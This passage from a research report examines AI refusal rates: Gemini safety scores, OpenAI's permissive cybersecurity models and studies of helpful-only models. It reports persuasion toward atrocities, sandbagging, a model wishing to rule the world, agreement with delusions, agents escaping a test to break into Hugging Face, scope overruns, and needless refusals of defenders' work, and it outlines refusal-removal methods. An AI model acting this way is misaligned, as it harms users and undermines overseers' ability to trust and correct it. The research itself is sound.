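| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro had far fewer text violations than 2.5 Pro but more unjustified refusals, the reverse of what Google had aimed for with 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash improved on both measures. If Google's tests are sound, a model can refuse fewer harmless requests without breaking more rules, so the decline in 2.5 Flash's safety scores was not an unavoidable result of making the model more helpful.

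Google's written summaries can be more favourable than its figures. Google says that Gemini 3 Pro outperforms 2.5 Pro on safety, although violations rose on two of the three safety tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says that 3.1 Pro also outperforms its predecessor on safety, although text violations rose by 0.10 points. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google says that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly", but violations rose by 5.4 points, more than the April preview's 4.1-point rise on text.

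Google warns that results from different model cards are not directly comparable, so adding up the changes for the Flash models doesn't show whether the 2025 loosening has been reversed. Starting from the June 2025 release, the sum would put 3.5 Flash 1.7 points above 2.0 Flash on text violations. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a newer card, for Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October 2026.

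### FAR.AI's persuasion test

Outside researchers reached a very different verdict on Gemini 3 Pro. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* describes a test that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had designed to measure whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. The model under test is instructed to argue for a statement in a conversation with a second model, which plays a user with an opinion of their own. A third model assesses whether the first one tried to persuade. The original test covered 600 topics, ranging from harmless matters of taste to conspiracy theories and terrorist recruitment.

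*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which introduced the test, counts an attempt to persuade whether or not it succeeds. The results therefore measure whether a model attempts persuasion and do not show that anyone would have changed their mind.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) ran the test on newer models in February and reported the results in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The table gives results for topics that almost everyone would consider harmful, including mass murder, torture, human trafficking and child sexual abuse.

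| Model | Share of cases with a persuasion attempt |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Nearly 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | About 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | About 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 0% |

The researchers used no special technique to get around Gemini's safeguards, but their instructions said that the conversation was part of a research study and urged the model to argue as if its life depended on it. When they removed both sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion in 75% of cases, so the research framing may explain some of the compliance, but clearly not most of it.

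The reasoning setting, which determines how much the model thinks before it answers, had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all such requests at the low setting and about a quarter at the high setting. Kowal and colleagues concluded from the low-setting result that Gemini had worsened, but at the high setting Gemini 3 Pro's rate was below the 35% they report for 2.5 Pro. The GPT and Claude models stayed near zero at every setting, so a developer can evidently train a capable model to decline these requests.

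Google's tests and FAR.AI's can both be accurate. Kowal's team notes that leading models refuse nearly every direct request for help with a crime, yet many will try to persuade someone else to commit it. A safety test made up mostly of direct requests could miss this, even if it included some persuasion requests. If persuasion requests made up 1% of the prompts, a jump in compliance from 35% to 90% would add only 0.55 percentage points to the overall violation rate. A drop in violations on the other prompts could easily outweigh that.

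*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that some of the extreme replies in the 2025 test violated Google's own policies for Gemini, so a difference over rules does not explain the gap either, at least in the worst cases. FAR.AI told Google, which quickly began working on a fix for future models. Gemini 3 Pro came out that November, and at the low setting it performed much worse than 2.5 Pro.

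Google also tests how well its models can manipulate people, separately from whether they are willing to try. It found no significant increase in this ability for Gemini 3 Pro over earlier models. Kowal's team points out that one measure of changed opinions more than doubled from 2.5 Pro, and suspects a real effect, but the margins of error were too wide to tell. In August 2026 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash had some ability to influence people in one-to-one conversations, but not enough to reach the company's alert threshold.

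Google's push for helpfulness does not fully explain the persuasion results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from the generation that Google said refused too much, attempted persuasion on harmful topics almost every time. A model can therefore refuse too many harmless questions and still rarely refuse a particular kind of harmful request. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed instructions better but made far fewer attempts. Attempt rates for the Pro models also rose and fell sharply from one release to the next over the year, with no overall trend.

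### How harmless training can weaken caution

Google's explanation assumes that training a model to be helpful can make it less cautious as a side effect. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that this can happen when customers train a finished chatbot further for their own purposes. Even harmless, widely used training data unintentionally weakened the model's safety, though less than malicious data did. The paper warned that safeguards that restrict a model in use did not cover this risk.

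Training a model to answer harmless requests can also make it comply with harmful ones, through the same shared parameters that let refusals spread to harmless requests. Ordinary instruction data consist almost entirely of questions with direct answers, so nearly every training step pushes the model towards answering.

The subject of the later training may also matter. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested this with compassion for animals instead of refusal. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, that had been further trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about animal welfare. Using the same settings, they then trained one copy on 5,000 general questions and answers from the Dolly collection and another on 5,000 programming exercises.

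A language model graded each version's answers to 30 English questions in which animals' interests were at stake. In one, a farmer asks how to manage wild horses that are damaging his land. The version trained on general questions covered culling, fencing, permits and costs. The version trained on programming also named culling as perhaps the most effective option, but it discussed humane alternatives and the ethical difficulties too.

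| Training after the animal-welfare texts | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised, general questions | 35.7% |
| Supervised, programming | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, general helpfulness | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, programming | 30.3% |

Supervised training on general questions cut the score by 24.5 points. Supervised training on programming raised it slightly, but that gain could easily be due to chance. Reinforcement learning lowered the score far more with only 1,500 prompts, even when those prompts were about programming. Seawell and colleagues think general helpfulness training does more damage because it draws on the same parts of the model as moral judgement. They also suspect that a model rewarded for pleasing users learns not to raise ethical concerns nobody asked about. They did not measure either mechanism directly.

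Part of the loss may have come from reduced ability. On control questions within the test, the copy trained on general questions scored 22%, compared with 56% for the starting model and 78% for the programming copy. Dolly contains known errors and poorly written answers, so training on it could have damaged the model more broadly. The reinforcement learning runs did not use Dolly, but they used a different scoring model for each subject, so the subject alone may not explain the gap between the runs.

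The study has weaker evidence for its wider claim that helpfulness training also harms moral reasoning in general. On a second test with 67 English questions, the programming copy led by 25.5 points. When the researchers ran a version that added Malay and Hindi questions, its lead on the English part was only 2.8 points. The result for animals was more consistent, with the programming copy well ahead on questions in both English and other languages.

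### Why this does not prove Google's account

These experiments make Google's explanation believable. Google put more computing power into reinforcement learning for Gemini 2.5 and rewarded helpfulness, much as the researchers did on a tiny scale. In the EPFL experiment, which measured refusals directly, preference training on subjects other than safety made small models refuse fewer harmful requests.

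The researchers in these experiments, however, added harmless data and left safety out, whereas Google trained for safety and helpfulness together and monitored both. Google also deliberately corrected needless refusals, so it intended some of the loosening. Forgetting would probably have made the model less cautious on many subjects, whereas a deliberate change in what it refuses should mainly affect borderline requests. Google's account of mild violations in fiction fits a deliberate change better, but outsiders have not seen the flagged replies.

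Gemini 2.5 Flash also differed from 2.0 Flash in ways other than helpfulness training. Google used newer pretraining data, changed the architecture and trained the model to reason before answering. It also trained 2.5 Flash partly to imitate the predictions of a larger model. Any of these changes could have affected which requests it refused. To isolate the effect of instruction-following training, Google would need to compare two versions that differed only in that training. OpenAI made this kind of controlled comparison in its study of safe completions.

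The closest public evidence is the change in 2.5 Flash between the April preview and the June release. The preview scored 30.1 points higher than 2.0 Flash on instruction-following and had 4.1 points more text violations. The June release gained another 3.4 points on instruction-following, while text violations rose by another 4.6. If Google ran the same tests on both versions, better instruction-following is unlikely to fully explain the rise in violations, because the smaller gain came with the larger rise.

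## OpenAI's cybersecurity models for vetted users

Google's changes to Gemini reached everyone who used the model, but in 2026 OpenAI loosened refusals only for computer security, and only for people and companies it had vetted. It relaxed the filters around its ordinary models and trained separate models that refuse less. In August it published figures that allow a rough comparison of the two approaches.

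### Checking the user instead of the request

A request to find weaknesses in software is dual-use, because the user may want to fix the software or break into it. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this ambiguity as OpenAI's reason for starting a vetting programme on 5 February. Information about the user might reveal their purpose when the request doesn't.

OpenAI launched the programme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for classifying dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, OpenAI may release a model with that rating only with safeguards, and it lists trusted access as one of them, according to Fortune (2026).

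OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal login details. It also ran classifiers outside the model to detect suspicious activity. According to OpenAI's technical documentation page *Cyber Safety*, the company rerouted some flagged requests to a fallback model, and affected accounts could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access. A programmer could therefore lose access to the newer model without seeing a refusal.

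Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. Approved users still had to follow OpenAI's rules, which prohibit stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A week earlier, Anthropic had released its Mythos model to only about 40 organisations (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros*, 2026). OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate for a company to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend on objective criteria such as proof of identity.

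### Four generations of permissive models

In the April expansion, OpenAI also introduced the first model it had publicly described as retrained for this purpose. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-5.4-Cyber "lowers the refusal boundary for legitimate cybersecurity work". OpenAI fine-tuned the model from GPT-5.4 and also taught it new skills, including analyzing compiled software without its source code. By November, three more generations had followed.

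| Month in 2026 | Model | What OpenAI trained it to do | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Refuse less, analyse finished software | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber (preview) | Mainly refuse less | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Refuse less, find unknown flaws and show how attackers could use them | Approved users in the top access tier |
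| November | GPT-6 Cyber | The same kind of work, while staying within the authorised scope | Selected customers in the top access tier |

The May preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber comes closest to changing only what the model refuses. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI says it did not intend the preview to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5 and had "primarily trained" it to be more permissive. TestingCatalog reports that OpenAI released the full version on 22 June and that Altman claimed record performance on a security test.

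According to the May announcement, users without trusted access who asked GPT-5.5 for sensitive security help might see a notice from the outside safeguards that the chat had been flagged. Or the model itself might give a safe completion that offered only defensive help. Vetted users met fewer refusals from the classifiers, but OpenAI still blocked activities such as stealing login details and attacking other people's systems. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised work that still met with refusals, such as penetration testing, in which a client hires specialists to attack its own systems.

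In August OpenAI organised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved users ordinary models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual system-level guardrails. Daybreak Red gives them the retrained models.

### Removing filters compared with retraining

OpenAI published no refusal rates when it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber and the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives some figures from an OpenAI internal test of how often a model responds to advanced security requests.

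| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, outside guardrails removed | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

When OpenAI removed the guardrails outside the model, the share of requests Sol completed rose by only half a percentage point. The retrained version's share was another 93 points higher, so Sol's own training was the main obstacle to completing these requests.

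This does not mean that the filters are weak. A user gets an answer only if the filters let the exchange through and the model is willing to respond, so removing the filters makes little difference if the model refuses anyway:

completed with filters = completed without filters × share of those that the filters let through

The filters let through 75% of the requests Sol would otherwise have completed (1.5 ÷ 2.0). If they let through the same share for GPT-5.6-Cyber, it would complete about 71% of the requests. But that estimate is based on very few answers. If the test contained 400 requests, for example, Sol's two results would differ by just two requests. OpenAI would need to test GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the ordinary filters to show how much they stop when the model itself does not refuse. It gave no such figure in August.

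The test also covers only the most sensitive work. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and says the ordinary filters can block this work. Removing the filters may help much more with these tasks, but OpenAI published no completion rates for them.

OpenAI also did not report how often GPT-5.6-Cyber declines requests that even a vetted user should not make. Without that figure, the 95% completion rate cannot show whether the model is good at recognising legitimate work or answers almost anything about computer security. In the sample requests that OpenAI published in May and August, the users do not claim to have permission, so OpenAI seems to rely heavily on vetting the account beforehand.

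Anthropic appears to have taken a different approach. Its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are reportedly one model with different safeguards, and its Glasswing programme gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. If the two share a model, they are more like Sol with and without its filters than like Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber. Sol's results suggest that loosening the safeguards helps vetted users with the most sensitive requests only if the model itself is willing to answer them. Anthropic would then depend on safeguards outside the model to stop everyone else. But changing those safeguards could not affect what the model had learned about other subjects.

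### More willing, and sometimes more skilled

Capability tests count a refusal as a failure, so training a model to refuse less can make it look more skilled. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* concludes that the main change in GPT-5.6-Cyber was compliance, not "raw intelligence". This is a fair reading of the completion rates, but OpenAI had also trained the model for particular skills, and its other tests gave mixed results.

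GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). On a harder version of this task, with a standard limit on the number of steps, Sol did best. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to the retrained GPT-5.6-Cyber writing shorter, less detailed reports.

The evidence of added skill is clearer for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI based on its general model GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most security tasks, including those Astra attempted without refusing. Fewer refusals cannot explain the difference on those tasks. NewsBricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* reports completion rates of 100% for general safety and patching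 requests, 96% for building exploits and 97% for authorised attack exercises. These categories differ from those in the August test, so the figures do not show whether GPT-6 Cyber refuses less than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### The defenders' case

Security professionals had complained about refusals throughout the year. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The Next Web reports that when the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, about 100 researchers signed an open letter arguing that this took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk. Their argument depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some researchers say that even the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage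 against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is understandable given Sol's completion rate of 2.0%.

In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says its tests suggest that the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It argues that defenders can therefore gain from broad access now, but that this advantage may shrink as models improve.

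OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code, and Google issued a fix. They also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them.

These results show that the models can help defenders, but not that defenders needed a model that refuses less. OpenAI's own staff made the discoveries, and Sol had beaten GPT-5.6-Cyber on the test of finding and reporting flaws. Retraining is easier to justify for work that Sol usually refuses, such as proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw. In remarks that OpenAI chose to publish, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to solve some tasks that earlier models had failed to solve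 when tried on and off for several weeks. He credited both its better reasoning and fewer needless refusals.

### When vetting fails

An identity check confirms who a user is but can't predict what they will do with the model. An approved user may turn malicious, or someone may steal their account. The thief would then have a model that completes 95% of advanced requests, compared with 1.5% for the public version. Thousands of people take part in Daybreak. If it had 5,000 approved accounts and one in a thousand came under an attacker's control, five attackers would have access.

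OpenAI concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment", but thinks the benefit to defenders justifies them. It has also added protections over time:

- From 1 June, individual users of the most permissive models needed logins that resist phishing. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had this protection.
- From 1 September, every individual Daybreak account needed a hardware security key, a physical device used to log in.
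- For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts requests through its developer interface only from approved networks.

These steps make a stolen password much less useful. They do little to stop someone who passes the checks honestly and later misuses the model, so OpenAI also monitors use and requires legal declarations from users. It warned in April that it might limit access to permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain, because it can see less of what they do. In its announcements from February to August, OpenAI did not say how many applicants it had rejected or how many approved accounts it had suspended, so outsiders cannot judge how well the vetting works.

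Companies can also pass access on to their customers. The Next Web reports that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks may build the models into their own products and services. OpenAI can vet these companies, but much then depends on how the companies control what their customers ask the models to do.

Even with an honest user, a model can cause harm by going beyond its instructions. In July, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. But in a later test without added safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went outside its authorised scope in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, and in none when it was given safety instructions.

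OpenAI has apparently trained GPT-6 Cyber to answer far more security requests while still respecting limits on which systems it may attack. However, this result comes from the company's own test, and OpenAI included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in the model's training. If the test resembled that simulation, the model may do less well in unfamiliar situations.

### Refusals in other subjects

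Training a model to answer more security requests could also make it less cautious about fraud, weapons or other subjects, because compliance can spread from one kind of request to another, as refusals do. Broad anti-refusal training has had side effects, but OpenAI aimed its retraining only at cybersecurity.

OpenAI's August announcement does not show whether greater compliance with security requests spreads to other subjects. All the tests it reported for GPT-5.6-Cyber concerned computer security, and OpenAI promised further evaluations in a later system card. The results for GPT-5.5-Cyber weakly suggest that compliance does not spread automatically. That model was trained mainly to be more permissive, but it still left 42.7% of the advanced requests uncompleted. If the training did not affect all requests within computer security, it may have had little effect on requests in distant fields.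 However, OpenAI may have deliberately kept some of those refusals.

To test directly whether GPT-5.6-Cyber also refuses less outside security, researchers could give it and Sol the same harmful and harmless requests about biology, violence and self-harm, without outside filters. If the two models refused about equally often on both the harmful and the harmless requests, the lower refusal boundary would be confined to security. A difference could come from either the training to refuse less or the skills training. To find out which caused it, OpenAI would need a third version trained only to refuse less.

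OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, so that it can become stricter with users flagged as potentially high risk and refuse requests on a wider range of dual-use subjects. One model can therefore, at least in principle, be stricter with some users than with others. OpenAI could perhaps use the same technique to make a model less strict with vetted defenders, but it trained a separate model for them, GPT-6 Cyber, which also allowed it to add new skills.

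## Experiments with models trained never to refuse

Besides models that refuse less in one field, such as OpenAI's cybersecurity models, large developers train helpful-only versions of their models, which are meant to refuse nothing. They keep most of these for internal use. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) studied five helpful-only models and then trained more of their own. They found that training a model simply to stop refusing often changes it in other ways too. For example, it may agree with a user's delusions or recommend a crime in reply to a harmless question.

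### What helpful-only models are for

When a company tests whether its model could help someone do serious harm, a refusal doesn't show what the model can do, so the testers need a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The finished model refused the tasks. The helpful-only version, which was trained never to refuse, fell well short of what such a campaign would need. Its failure is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability than the finished model's refusals are.

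Khursheed's team adds that a company may want a helpful-only model to help train new models with different values, since an ordinary model might resist. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) suggest using helpful-only models to write harmful examples for training filters, and as a baseline for judging other models. If a safety-trained model answers a harmful request much as a helpful-only model does, its safety training has failed on that request.

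Capability tests are reliable only if the helpful-only model does its best. If a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately fails a third of those, it will score 40%, and the company will underestimate the danger. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Anthropic looked for it in 850 transcripts of Opus 5 tests, 500 of them from chemical and biological tests of a helpful-only version. An automated grader flagged 18 transcripts as at least slightly strange or concerning, and only two of those involved biological tasks. In one of the two, the model considered mentioning some limitations but left them out of its answer. Anthropic saw no sign that sandbagging had affected the results, though it calls the check lightweight.

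Outside researchers rarely get to use the companies' helpful-only models, so Zhao and Dong made their own, called Jinx, from freely downloadable ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B refused 89% of 100 harmful requests, and the Jinx version refused none. It also lost some general ability, with accuracy falling from 67% to 63% on graduate-level science questions and from 87% to 80% on mathematics problems. Zhao and Dong warned against giving the models to ordinary users, but argued in August 2025 that open models were not yet capable enough for this to add much risk, an argument that gets weaker as open models improve.

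### Problems in five existing models

Three of the five models that Khursheed and colleagues tested were Anthropic's, the helpful-only counterparts of Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. The other two were Jinx-32B and an "abliterated" copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its parameters directly instead of training it on new examples.

| Problem | Models in which it stood out |
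|---|---|
| Misaligned replies to harmless questions | Jinx (often), the altered Qwen, Sonnet 4 (rarely) |
| Leftover refusals of harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5 (often), Opus 4.5 (sometimes) |
| Regret after complying | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agreement with users' delusions | Jinx, the altered Qwen, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 |
| Compliance despite an instruction to refuse | Most of the five |
| More sandbagging than in the ordinary version | Opus 4.5 |

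In one test, the models answered eight open-ended questions from earlier research. Jinx suggested dangerous or criminal acts, expressed a wish to rule the world, and occasionally claimed to have been told to ignore human laws, though nobody had told it to. Sonnet 4 gave misaligned replies much less often, and they were usually milder. It tended to write that it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Khursheed's team considers this preference a natural result of training against refusals, but notes that it could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

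When the researchers questioned Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 about harmful replies they had just given, both often expressed regret and called the replies inappropriate. Yet most of the five models kept helping with harmful requests even when their system prompt explicitly told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. A model that followed every instruction would have refused, so these models seem to have partly lost the ability to refuse, rather than learned to refuse only when told to.

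The models also commonly agreed with delusions. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned not to refuse harmful requests may also stop questioning absurd statements. This could matter more to ordinary users than models expressing a wish to rule the world, because someone losing touch with reality may not ask for anything a filter would flag as harmful.

The sandbagging test used simple arithmetic. The system prompt gave the model a goal, and the model then found information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. Ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the situation as a test and refused to lower its score. The helpful-only version more often put the goal first and gave wrong answers. In a sense it was being obedient, but its main job is to show what it can do, and deliberate wrong answers hide that.

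The survey can't show which kind of training caused which problem. The developers have not published how they made these models, and the amount of misalignment varied widely among them.

### How narrow training can have broad effects

Jinx's replies resemble emergent misalignment, which some commentators had suggested as a possible cause of Grok's antisemitic posts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley and others discovered the effect. After they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, it gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Wang's team, at OpenAI, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and after using reinforcement learning to reward bad advice.

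Their explanation, like Anthropic's persona selection model, starts from the idea that a language model can play many characters. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice can strengthen that character, and the model then behaves like it on other subjects.

To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, about 2.1 million in this case. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then raised the activity of each feature in the original model and lowered that of the most promising ones in the misaligned models. The most effective feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original model misaligned,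 and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, looked at the features whose activity had fallen rather than risen. The feature that fell most is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and seems to represent the usual helpful assistant. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Training on bad advice therefore appears to weaken the assistant character as well as strengthen a worse one.

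Training on only about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced the misalignment rate to 0.5%.

In Wang's data, a user asks for something innocent and gets a bad answer, which suggests an assistant that wants to do harm. Anti-refusal training instead uses examples in which a user asks for something harmful and gets it, which may suggest only an obedient assistant. So it isn't obvious that anti-refusal training should make a model malicious.

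OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o showed a narrower effect. OpenAI made it by removing safety-related requests and refusals from the training data, then rewarding the model for answering everything. On 44 test questions, 7% of its replies counted as misaligned, meaning they showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. In about half of these, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked for help with an everyday problem. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. OpenAI had trained the model to provide such material on request, and the model had apparently started offering it to people who had not asked.

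Further training on harmless text written by people raised the misalignment score to as much as triple its original level, about 21%. Most of the extra misaligned replies were of the same few kinds. Wang's team does not know whether this would happen with other models.

The scores warrant some caution. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, an informal report by other researchers, describes a test in which many answers classed as "misaligned" did not seem misaligned to them. Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader than the original study and checked a sample by hand, which makes their figures more reliable.

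### Training three models to stop refusing

To isolate the effects of anti-refusal training, Khursheed and colleagues applied it to three models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained the models first on examples of compliance and then with reinforcement learning, mixing in mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

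The trained models showed many of the problems in the survey. They agreed with users too readily, often kept complying when told to refuse, and very often expressed regret when asked about a harmful reply. Haiku and the Qwen models also gave some misaligned answers, generally more often as training went on. The change was subtle in Haiku, which often expressed a wish for greater capabilities but only occasionally wrote something highly inappropriate unprompted.

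The researchers also trained control models, replacing the examples of harmful compliance with the same amount of harmless data. These models still complied with few harmful requests and did not become egregiously misaligned. The research behind Google's account of Gemini showed that harmless training can also weaken a model's caution, but here it had much less effect than the anti-refusal examples.

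The control and the rise during training are good evidence that the compliance examples caused the misalignment. But the control covered only supervised training, so it does not show how much reinforcement learning added. A second control, with the same reinforcement learning but rewards only for harmless tasks, would show that.

All the training examples were in English, but the Qwen models also complied with most harmful requests in Chinese. They also refused fewer questions on political topics that are sensitive in China.

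### Different ways of complying

The effect of training a model on harmful replies can depend on which model wrote them. Khursheed's team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on three sets of replies to the same harmful prompts, each set written by a different model. These included helpful-only models and ordinary models that the researchers had tricked into complying. The team kept only replies that a grader judged harmful, yet the three sets produced different amounts of misalignment.

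If the grader judged the replies correctly, something in them other than their harmfulness must have caused the difference. In a discussion under the post, one of the researchers called these experiments cursory and said the team couldn't draw any stronger conclusion from them.

The tone of the compliant answers used in training may be one factor. A reader commenting on the same post described a week of informal experiments in which neutral, plainly worded compliance caused much less misalignment than openly obedient or enthusiastic compliance. The reader also reported that examples about weapons, drugs and sabotage caused most of the misalignment, and that adding examples about torture or genocide did not make it worse. These results are unpublished and came without figures, so they justify running a proper experiment but little more.

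Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related experiment in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They generated answers to harmless questions about health, careers and car maintenance in the voice of an evil character, a sycophantic one that complied too readily, or one that confidently made things up. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers and, for comparison, other copies on answers that were merely wrong.

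The evil answers made both models clearly misaligned, while the wrong answers caused almost no misalignment. General knowledge hardly changed after training on the evil answers but declined after training on the wrong ones. The misalignment therefore seems to have come from the kind of character the answers implied, not just from damage to the model.

The result for wrong answers conflicts with Wang's, in which similar bad advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Model size may be part of the reason. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, argues that stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment (interview summarised in Qureshi, 2026). If he is right, tests on small models will underestimate the side effects of anti-refusal training on large ones.

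Su's team also found that the sycophantic character carried over to other subjects much more strongly than the evil one. Examples of a model doing whatever the user asks are similar to examples of sycophancy, so this finding could help explain why agreement with delusions was so common among the helpful-only models, including Opus 4.5, which showed little other misalignment.

### Removing refusals on one subject

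OpenAI's retraining for cybersecurity left open whether greater compliance in one subject spreads to others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They trained copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, to stop refusing either cybersecurity requests or a broader group of harmful requests that they call "safety". They did this without showing the models any harmful answers, then measured refusals on seven subjects. The table shows refusals on three of those subjects before and after training.

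| Refusals removed | Model | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Mistral | 67% → 6% | 94% → 64% | 97% → 95% |
| Cybersecurity | Qwen | 93% → 10% | 98% → 91% | 100% → 95% |
| Safety | Mistral | 67% → 10% | 94% → 37% | 97% → 40% |
| Safety | Qwen | 93% → 13% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 62% |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had a limited effect on refusals in other subjects, apart from a 30-point drop in Mistral's refusals of safety requests. Removing safety refusals affected refusals in almost every subject, and reduced cybersecurity refusals nearly as much as training aimed directly at them. Mushtaq and colleagues found a likely reason in Mistral's internal activity before the training. The activity for safety requests overlapped with that for all the other subjects, while the activity for cybersecurity requests mainly resembled that for safety requests.

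The researchers restored many of the lost refusals by adding examples of refusals on the other subjects. The Mistral copy with safety refusals removed then declined about 70% of cybersecurity requests, as many as before any training, but only 57% of requests involving bias. When the researchers trained Mistral on examples of compliance and added the same kind of refusals, it declined 99% of cybersecurity requests and 96% of those involving bias, but still only 28% of safety requests.

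Mushtaq's team calls the spread emergent misalignment but measured only lost refusals, not malice or bad advice. The results are still useful for judging a model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. They suggest that a developer can loosen refusals on one well-defined subject and keep most of the others, provided it tests for spillover and includes refusals on other subjects in the training data.

### A written character for a model that complies

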